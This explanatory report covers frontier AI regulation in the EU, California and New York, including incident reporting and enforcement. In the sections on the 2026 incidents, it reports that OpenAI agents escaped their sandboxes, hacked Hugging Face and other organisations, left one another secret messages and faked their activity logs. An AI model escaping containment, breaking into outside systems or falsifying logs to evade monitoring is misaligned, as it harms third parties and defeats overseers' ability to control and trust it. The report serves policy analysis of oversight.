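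Signing the code is voluntary, but every provider must comply with the Act. A signatory can point to the code to show that it complies, while any other provider must show the Commission that it has "alternative adequate means" of meeting the same duties. The code has no penalties of its own, so the Commission could fine a signatory only for breaching the Act.

Signing the code still has advantages. Christoph explains that the Commission has promised signatories more trust, while other providers can expect to receive more requests for information and to have to answer them in greater detail. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories also expected smaller fines. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

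Kroet (2025) counted 26 companies among the first signatories on 1 August 2025. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

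Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.AI were not on the list of signatories either. All four companies still have the same legal duties as the signatories for any model they offer in the EU.

### One model from planning to release

Suppose an American company that has signed the whole code decides on 1 March 2027 to train a model with 7 × 10^25 FLOP. Because it knows the model will cross the threshold, it must notify the Commission by 15 March. It could argue that the model will be an exception, but that would be hard if it were also telling investors that the model will be one of the best in the world.

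If it notifies on the last day, it has until 12 April to approve a safety framework for the model. The AI Office must receive an unredacted copy within five business days of the approval. The framework explains how the company will decide whether risks are acceptable. For this it needs measurable "tiers" of dangerous capability, at least one of which the model hasn't reached, for each of four risks:

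- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- large-scale cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers
- loss of human control over the model.

The framework must also say who is responsible for these risks. In the code's preferred arrangement, a board committee oversees the work, and a senior executive who doesn't also run research or products monitors it. Another executive, such as the head of research, manages the risks, and an audit function checks that the system works. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) says this measure needs clarification more than any other part of the code's commitment on responsibility. The arrangement closely resembles the one in the White House accord of September 2026, but in the EU it helps a company meet a legal duty.

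During training, the company runs quick tests at points it has chosen in advance, for example each time the compute doubles. It also has to protect the model's weights with defences that should withstand, at a minimum, ten experienced hackers with several months and a budget of €1 million. The defences must also guard against insiders, which the code defines to include the model itself if it tries to copy its weights elsewhere.

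Training ends on 1 July, and the full risk assessment begins. The company's evaluators need access to a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible, and the code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one that has already passed an assessment, or the company searched properly and couldn't find anyone qualified. In the second case, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

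Suppose the tests show the model can help a novice grow a dangerous virus, which puts it in a higher tier than any of the company's earlier models. The company adds filters and trains the model to refuse such requests. It then has testers attack these safeguards and repeats the assessment. If the risk is still unacceptable by the company's own criteria, the code commits the company not to release the model. The company also can't continue development until it has dealt with the problem.

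The second assessment goes well, and the company plans a release for 1 September, which no official has to approve. By then it must meet the requirements of Article 53, including publishing a training summary, and have a representative in the EU. It must also give the AI Office a Model Report, which explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and what would change that conclusion. The report includes all the relevant test results and at least five randomly chosen examples from each evaluation. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send a shorter report first and deliver the full one up to 15 business days late, by 22 September.

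After release, the company must monitor how people use the model and give outside researchers free access for testing. It can't retaliate against researchers who follow its disclosure rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. The company must update the Model Report at least every six months while the model is among its most capable, unless the model hasn't changed or the company will release a better one in less than a month.

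Now suppose the company learns on 11 October that hackers have stolen the weights. It has five days to send the AI Office a first report, so the deadline is 16 October. The code sets different limits for other incidents:

| Harm involving the model | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
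| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company then sends updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

If the company had refused to sign the code, it would still have to notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report the theft and protect the weights. But the code's exact deadlines would not bind it. It would have to persuade the Commission that its own methods were adequate, and officials would probably compare them with the code.

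### Can a company judge its own risks?

The company in this example wrote the criteria, chose the testers and decided that its model had passed. It had spent heavily on training, and every week of delay would have cost it sales. Such a company has an incentive to set its tiers too high or to stop testing once the results look acceptable. Outside evaluators help, but the provider still makes the final decision.

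The provider doesn't have the final say, because since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand its file and penalise it for incomplete or misleading answers. If the file isn't enough, or if the scientific panel raises an alert, the office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Christoph notes that it can also request the source code. It can then require the company to reduce a risk or, in serious cases, take the model off the market. CAISI in the United States has none of these powers.

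A written self-assessment also makes these checks easier. If a company states that its model can't help a novice grow a virus, the AI Office can test that specific claim. Without the framework and the Model Report, officials would first have to work out what the company believed and why.

This answers much of the criticism but not all of it. The AI Office may receive the Model Report on release day or even later, so officials will often check a model after people have started using it. If the weights are public, a recall can't retrieve copies already downloaded. The Act also sets no maximum level of risk, so a company and the AI Office could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether to release the model.

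The reply also depends on the AI Office having enough experts to challenge a frontier laboratory. When the code came out, the experts who led work on its safety chapter called for the office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. They praised the unit's staff but said the staff had too little time to follow frontier developments. They also recommended copying UK AISI, which had used higher pay and faster hiring to recruit from leading laboratories.

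According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions and use its formal powers if these aren't enough. Those discussions had been under way for a year when the powers took effect. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

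## How has the EU used its enforcement powers?

The European Commission gained its powers to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026. By early December it had publicly used only the mildest of these powers, a demand for information, and had announced no model evaluation, order or fine under these duties. But it was reportedly preparing formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems.

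### The powers and the largest possible fine

The Commission acts through its AI Office and gets its powers from four articles of the Act. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) sets out these articles.

| Power | Article | Publicly used by early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Demand documents and information | 91 | Yes |
| Evaluate a model, and demand access to it | 92 | No |
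| Order a provider to meet its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | 93 | No |
| Fine a provider | 101 | No |

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the calculation is:

3% × €20 billion = €600 million

The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million, but a start-up with a turnover of €50 million could in theory be fined 30% of it. Some news reports mention fines of up to 7% of turnover, but Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* explains that those are for practices the Act bans outright.

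Refusing access to a model or misleading officials can also lead to a fine, even if the model turns out to be safe.

Before its enforcement powers began in August, the Commission relied on companies to cooperate voluntarily. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that OpenAI had offered the EU access to a new model, while Anthropic was still under pressure to do the same with Claude Mythos. Anthropic had also declined a meeting about Mythos with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said that once the powers began, the Commission would make sure it got access if it needed it.

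### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The test environments were supposed to keep the models off the internet, but agents running on two of the models escaped through weaknesses in those environments. The agents then used an unpatched flaw to break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets.

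*EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) gives the most detailed figures. More than 700 agents escaped OpenAI's internal controls during the tests. They ran code on 41 of the machines behind Hugging Face's live service and downloaded four private code repositories. On 1 October OpenAI said it had warned more than 100 organisations that its agents might have accessed their systems.

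Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its own test runs and found three in which Claude models had got into outside organisations' systems. The company blamed a misunderstanding with its testing partner that had left the models with internet access when they should have been isolated. It stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July and notified the organisations on 27 July. By late September it had disclosed a fourth case.

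The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI studied the OpenAI incident. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio says that researchers had long named three conditions for losing control of an AI system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. All three were present in July. The panel thinks the immediate lesson is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity, but it is more concerned that current training can produce agents that knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done.

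Loss of control is one of the systemic risks the Act covers, and the Commission's power to punish providers that neglect this risk took effect within weeks of the breach.

### What OpenAI told the AI Office, and when

Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report from the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

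Commission officials, however, told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them privately before the incidents became public, and that both would send more information (Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). If so, Benifei was wrong about the Commission, though he may well have been right about how Parliament found out.

As a signatory of the Code of Practice, OpenAI had five days to report a serious breach. The officials didn't say what day OpenAI contacted them, so nobody outside the company and the Commission can tell whether it met that deadline.

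The timing of incident reports came into question again in September. OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report, but Regnier would not say when. Cornelißen points out that the Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and that OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the episode for weeks before the company confirmed it. On 11 September researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had also attacked RubyGems, a library of shared software, in May.

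The Commission could publish the dates of these reports without revealing anything useful to hackers. That would let outsiders judge whether the reporting duty works.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents model providers in the EU, so this is close to a first-hand account. The date also fits Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, in which the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in an interview that the Commission had used the powers for the first time that week.

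Other accounts give later dates. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed the requests at its midday press briefing on 1 September. The requests cannot have been sent or first announced on 29 August, another date in circulation, because the news had already been public for three days by then.

The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to a spokesman cited in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). They covered two subjects, and the larger group of companies had to explain how they complied with EU copyright rules. Many developers had published only a sketchy summary of their training data or none, and some had ignored informal questions about copyright.

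Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about safety. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know:

- how companies stop people, or an AI system, from stealing a model
- how much access they give to outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how they monitor a model's use after release.

These questions closely follow the Act's safety duties, but not every leading developer had to answer them in August. Virkkunen said the Commission had left out some companies because it was already in close contact with them. A company that cooperated informally could therefore avoid a formal request for a while.

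The AI Office called each letter a "Simple request for information". If a company doesn't reply, the Commission can send a further request, and can fine the company if it still doesn't reply. The general-purpose duties count as in force and used because the Commission has demanded documents under threat of a penalty. The powers to evaluate models, issue orders and impose fines are still untested.

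### From questions to formal cases

At a press briefing on 11 September, Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not publicly mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents before.

By then OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the breaches. According to a Euronews report summarised in Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), the AI Office found the documents inadequate and sent both companies formal requests. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported these requests on 9 October, although some accounts date them to 14 October, when Virkkunen discussed enforcement in a speech in Dublin.

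On 9 October the European Commission also convened the Act's scientific panel for a special meeting on loss of control. The experts discussed the prospect of AI systems that improve themselves and whether humans can still monitor new models. Virkkunen told the panel that one of the Commission's questions was whether companies run their models in environments the models can't escape.

In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and security. The Commission also asked about reports that frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

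Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission could open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. This is the best evidence that the Commission had not yet ordered an evaluation or a change to either company's models.

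ENISA had been testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra since September at the latest. But these tests don't appear to be evaluations under Article 92. Agence Europe reports that Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos before the AI Office could demand it.

### Does the Act cover an accident during testing?

The main legal obstacle is Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Both companies' agents escaped during tests, so several lawyers think the Act doesn't apply. Commission officials reply that the exemption no longer applies once the effects reach people outside the laboratory, such as Hugging Face's users in the EU. Bloomberg's sources suggested instead treating the breaches as a failure to assess the risks of internal research.

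The Commission's position makes practical sense, because an experiment that breaks into another company's systems is no longer just an experiment, and the Act's duty to assess systemic risks also covers development. But the exemption explicitly mentions testing, so OpenAI and Anthropic would have a serious argument in court.

Much may depend on whether each model was already on the EU market when its agents escaped. Anthropic's three cases involved Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal test model. The exemption fits the internal model best. When journalists asked in September which versions were available in the EU, the Commission declined to answer.

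Timing could also cause a dispute, because the July breaches happened before the Commission could impose fines. The Commission has a stronger case over anything the companies have told it since August. If either company gave a misleading answer in October, the Commission could fine that company without first settling whether the Act covers tests.

### Staff and procedural rules

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the AI Office had 145 staff in July. Most did not supervise developers. The regulation and compliance team had 34 people and the AI safety team had 38. These two teams now have to read the replies from more than 30 companies while preparing what could be the first cases under these rules.

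The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all of them went to the safety team, it would have 76 people, well short of the 100 that experts behind the Code of Practice recommended in 2025. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit, argued that such a small staff should concentrate on the few companies that build the most capable models. The copyright requests probably took time away from that work, although the Commission has to enforce the copyright duties too.

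The office gets some help from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and from Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor who advises it on testing. It has also opened channels for whistleblowers, complaints from the public, and companies that build products on someone else's model. These channels could matter a great deal for safety. For example, an employee may know about an escaped agent long before the company reports it.

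On 12 October the Commission published draft rules for conducting some of its cases. According to Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, the Commission would have five years to impose a fine, and any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. If a breach ended in January 2027, the Commission would normally have until January 2032 to impose a fine. An investigative step in January 2030 would extend the deadline to January 2035, and further steps could extend it to January 2037 at the latest. The draft would let companies see the evidence against them only through outside advisers.

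These rules would cover AI *systems*, the products built on models, when the same company makes both or when the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. They could apply to a case about a chatbot OpenAI built on its own model, but would not apply to a case about the model itself, such as how OpenAI tested it. The consultation closed on 9 November, and the Commission planned to adopt the rules by the end of the year.

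### What survived the Digital Omnibus

While the AI Office was preparing to enforce the Act, the EU was also simplifying it. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment the Commission proposed in November 2025, came into force on 27 July 2026. It mainly delayed the duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring and other decisions that can seriously affect people's lives. These duties now start on 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

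The simplification amendment also made the Act stricter in one area by adding a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent (known as "nudification" apps). The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026.

The delays did not affect the duties for general-purpose models or the date when the Commission could start enforcing them. The amendment also made the AI Office the direct supervisor of the AI systems that the draft procedural rules cover. According to Rijo, this role came with powers that include inspections, binding commitments and daily penalty payments.

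Lawmakers weakened the high-risk duties by postponing them for more than a year, so critics can fairly call the Omnibus a retreat on protecting people from ordinary AI systems. It was not a retreat on frontier safety, because it left intact the general-purpose duties, which matter most for catastrophic risk.

### Pressure from Washington and from industry

The Commission received its new powers during a wider dispute with the United States over digital rules. In July it fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". A large AI Act fine against OpenAI or Anthropic would almost certainly provoke a similar reaction.

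Some of the industry's resistance has been quieter, such as the incomplete training summaries that led to the copyright requests. But not all companies want weaker enforcement. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller European technology firms, complained in July that Europe had responded to the Hugging Face breach with "silence". Smaller firms that depend on other companies' models have good reason to want those models controlled.

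The Commission has said publicly that it considers the existing law sufficient and will use it. Virkkunen said on 9 October that the Act was adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). In private, the Commission has preferred what one official called a "constructive dialogue" with providers. It is also seeking international rules through the G7, the G20 and the UN, and hopes the Democrats' victory in the November midterms will make the United States more willing to agree.

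Several civil-society groups think this approach is too gentle. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain urged EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and recalls. They also argued that the EU needs its own way to check claims about training compute and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on what companies report about themselves.

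American pressure may have made the Commission more cautious, but its pace so far doesn't prove it. It sent its first requests about three weeks after it gained the power to. If it opens formal cases in December or January, it will have moved about as quickly as it did under the Digital Services Act, when it took a few months to open its first case against X. A small staff and an unsettled legal question could also explain why it hasn't gone further.

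Touzet predicted in July that the first three to six months of enforcement would shape later enforcement for years. The sixth month ends in early February 2027, shortly after the Commission is due to decide whether to open its first cases.

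## What do the California and New York frontier laws require?

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, was the first of its kind in the United States. Since 1 January 2026 it has required large developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it, but it leaves most of the plan's content to them. New York's RAISE Act will require much the same from 1 January 2027, with faster incident reports and a new regulator.

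### Who has to comply with SB 53

Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer when it trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. It is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large developers (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The think tank, writing soon after the governor signed the law, cited outside estimates that only a few models exceeded the compute threshold.

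Revenue alone doesn't bring a company under the law. A corporation that earns $100 billion a year has no duties as a frontier developer if its largest model is below the compute threshold, as Llama 3 was. A start-up that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP but earned only $50 million has a lighter set of duties. If a big company takes control of that start-up, the parent's revenue counts too, and the full set applies.

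Under the lighter set, the start-up must publish a short report with each new frontier model, tell the state about critical safety incidents, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But SB 53's penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so California's attorney general could not use it to seek a penalty if the start-up hid an incident. For smaller companies, these duties therefore fail part of the first test for a binding measure.

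### A safety plan in the company's own words

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires each large developer's plan, called a "frontier AI framework", to describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects. Several, such as capability thresholds, safeguards, outside evaluators and security for unreleased weights, resemble parts of the EU's Code of Practice. The framework must also cover models the company uses only internally, including the risk that one of them gets around its overseers.

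"Approaches" is weaker than the wording of an earlier draft, which would have made developers describe their testing procedures "in specific detail", according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). Under the final wording, a company could arguably address outside evaluators by explaining that it rarely uses them.

The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

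SB 53 requires a large developer to keep the commitments in its own framework. Suppose a developer has committed in its framework to have outside experts test whether every new model could help with biological weapons. If a rival announces a launch and the developer then releases its own model without the tests, the developer has broken the law, even if the model turns out to be harmless.

SB 53 sets no maximum level of risk, requires no particular test and doesn't forbid the release of a model that fails one. If a developer's framework promises only to "consider" outside tests, the developer could consider them, decide against them and release a model that can help a novice grow a virus, and it would probably still comply. The EU's AI Act sets a firmer minimum, because its duties to test models and reduce risks apply whatever a provider has promised.

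A company can also weaken its promises. It must review its framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. It could drop a commitment on 1 June, release a model on 2 June and explain the change on 1 July. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a finding by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain red lines. SB 53 doesn't prevent such changes, but it makes them harder to hide.

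### What a fine would cost

The attorney general can sue a large developer for any of four failures:

- not publishing or sending a required document, or producing one that doesn't meet the law's requirements
- making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework
- not reporting a critical safety incident
- not following its own framework.

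Penalties under SB 53 depend on severity and can reach $1 million per violation. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion earns that in about 26 minutes, and the AI Act's maximum fine for a company of that size is 600 times as high. SB 53 doesn't explain how to count violations, so the total could be much higher if a court counted each missing document or broken promise separately. Even then, the publicity from a lawsuit would probably worry a large developer more than the money.

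The rule against misleading statements may be the most useful of the four. For example, a developer can't claim that outside testers approved a model they never saw. But the rule exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, so the attorney general would have to show more than a mistake.

### Reports for the public and summaries for the state

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller developer's report must cover little more than the release date, a way to contact the developer, the supported languages and output types, the intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the extent to which it involved outside evaluators, and the other steps it took to follow its framework.

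Leading companies already published most of this in system cards, the documents that accompany their releases, and SB 53 accepts a system card as the report. Companies can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

The report is due only when a company makes a model available to others, and giving it to an outside evaluator doesn't count. A company could therefore use a very capable model internally for months without publishing anything about it. But a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets and reports to the office in writing.

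These summaries could be the most valuable documents the law produces, since the greatest danger may come from models the public hasn't seen. They are also the hardest for outsiders to judge, because SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law and only people in the office with a specific need to know may read them. A company that made no assessment would have nothing to summarise, as under Executive Order 14110, although it might then have broken the internal-use part of its own framework.

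### Which accidents a developer must report

AGORA's copy of SB 53 gives four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

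Developers normally have 15 days to report an incident. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The first item on the list is surprisingly narrow. A company that must report stolen weights within five days under the EU's code has to report the theft in California only if someone dies or is injured as a result. By then the thieves may have had the model for months, and the state will have lost its chance to prepare. SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers has a wider definition that includes thefts of weights that damage only property, but the drafters did not use it for the reporting duty.

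A report can also be very short. The state's form must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review what developers send, but doesn't give it the power to inspect a laboratory or test a model.

### Did California get a report about OpenAI's escaped agents?

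No SB 53 report is publicly known for any of the summer 2026 incidents, including the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a state assembly committee on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The site also reported that SB 53 did not cover the incidents that later came to light at Anthropic and Meta either.

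OpenAI may have told California informally. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities but didn't name them. The state keeps incident reports confidential, so outsiders can't rule out that OpenAI filed one voluntarily.

Snow was clearly right about the first three kinds of incident, since nobody is known to have died or been injured and no known damage came close to $1 billion. The fourth kind is harder to judge. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but the exclusion applies only to tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack.

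The agents did seem to deceive OpenAI. They left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI research nonprofits. Faking a log looks very much like a deceptive technique for subverting a developer's monitoring. The nonprofits published their report in late August, after the hearing, so Snow may not have known about the logs when he testified.

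The state could still reasonably decide that no report was due, because SB 53 doesn't define "materially increased catastrophic risk". A model that fakes a log to hide cheating on a test has not obviously become more likely to kill 50 people. But a model that can escape its test environment, break into another company and cover its tracks has shown most of the abilities needed for a catastrophic cyberattack. If the fourth category doesn't cover that, it is hard to think of a realistic event short of disaster that it would cover.

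The public learned about the hack because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. OpenAI also set the limits of the outside investigation. Mission Local reports that METR and Redwood could examine only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular behaviour in May. The researchers also agreed not to investigate how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. A state investigator with legal powers would not have had to accept those terms.

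In August, OpenAI said that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It had previously opposed the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees can often tell whether a company has broken a promise about internal testing, which outsiders usually can't. SB 53 therefore forbids frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" who warns the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Companies also can't use contracts to prevent such warnings.

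Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for complaints and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. Directors and officers who are not accused in a complaint receive the complaints every quarter. In court, the employee only has to show that the warning probably contributed to the punishment. The company then needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the employee anyway, a difficult standard to meet.

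The weak point of California's whistleblower protections is who they cover. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The bill history in CalMatters shows that legislators changed "an employee" to "a covered employee", which the final text limits to people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

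SB 53's special whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for dealing with critical safety incidents. If an engineer who maintains servers notices that an AI agent has been editing its own logs, that protection doesn't apply to her. California's general whistleblower law would still protect her if she reported what she reasonably believed to be a violation of the law. But SB 53 makes few dangerous acts illegal, so the agent's behavior may not break any law, and she might not be protected for reporting it, even though a member of the safety team would be.

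### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, within six weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's framework called for safeguards on models with a high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. OpenAI had put the new model in that category but did not appear to have added the safeguards before release.

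OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It argued that it needed the extra safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work alone for long periods, and it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. It admitted that the wording was "ambiguous" and had tried to clarify its intent in the model's safety report.

This dispute arose because, under SB 53, the company that writes the rule also interprets it. Here, the company gave its interpretation in the same document that announced it had complied. A court could reject such an interpretation, but only if the attorney general brought a case. No penalty is publicly known to have followed the complaint.

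The complaint still shows that publication has some value. Because of SB 53, a watchdog could accuse OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking the law by departing from its framework, rather than only of breaking its word, and the company had to defend its interpretation in public. California could also reduce the ambiguity, for instance by requiring each framework to state precisely which test result triggers which safeguard.

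### From a subpoena to a lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is the only official who can seek penalties under SB 53. Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reported in February that he was building an AI accountability programme. His office was also investigating xAI over non-consensual sexualised images, which SB 53 does not cover.

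California Attorney General Bonta opened an investigation of OpenAI in September, after the Hugging Face hack, and around the start of October his office subpoenaed the company for more details about the security of its models and the risks they pose. Duball reports this sequence in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, and CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* also links the subpoena to several incidents. Unlike METR and Redwood, Bonta did not need OpenAI's permission to ask what it knew and when.

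Bonta sued OpenAI on Monday 16 November, according to *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Holtzclaw, 2026). He alleges that OpenAI built its agents with too few safeguards and too little monitoring to keep users safe (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) also describes a case about missing safeguards.

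That evidence alone doesn't show that this is the first enforcement of SB 53. Missing safeguards could breach OpenAI's own framework, which would bring the case under the law. But SB 53 doesn't require adequate safeguards, and an attorney general can use older laws on negligence, nuisance or unfair business practices against a company whose product harms others. California attorneys general could also issue investigative subpoenas long before SB 53.

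SB 53 therefore counts as "in force but untested". Developers have responded to it. Anthropic, for example, published a framework written for the law in December 2025, shortly before it took effect. But no authority is publicly known to have used a power that SB 53 created. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. If Bonta's case includes a claim under SB 53, the label should change to "in force and used".

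### Is disclosure enough without inspections?

*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a November 2026 report from the Carnegie Endowment, makes the best case for SB 53's approach. It argues that legislating too early may lock in bad rules, while waiting may leave the public exposed. Developers know most about their own models, so the law lets them design their safeguards but makes them disclose the evidence. Officials can then check it and write better rules later. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, also considers mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

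SB 53 mostly lacks ways to check whether companies comply. ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger AI regulation, objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), soon after the law passed, that the state had no systematic way to verify compliance. It expected enforcement to depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Events in 2026 largely matched that expectation. A watchdog raised the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, and the state investigated OpenAI after the companies had published what happened.

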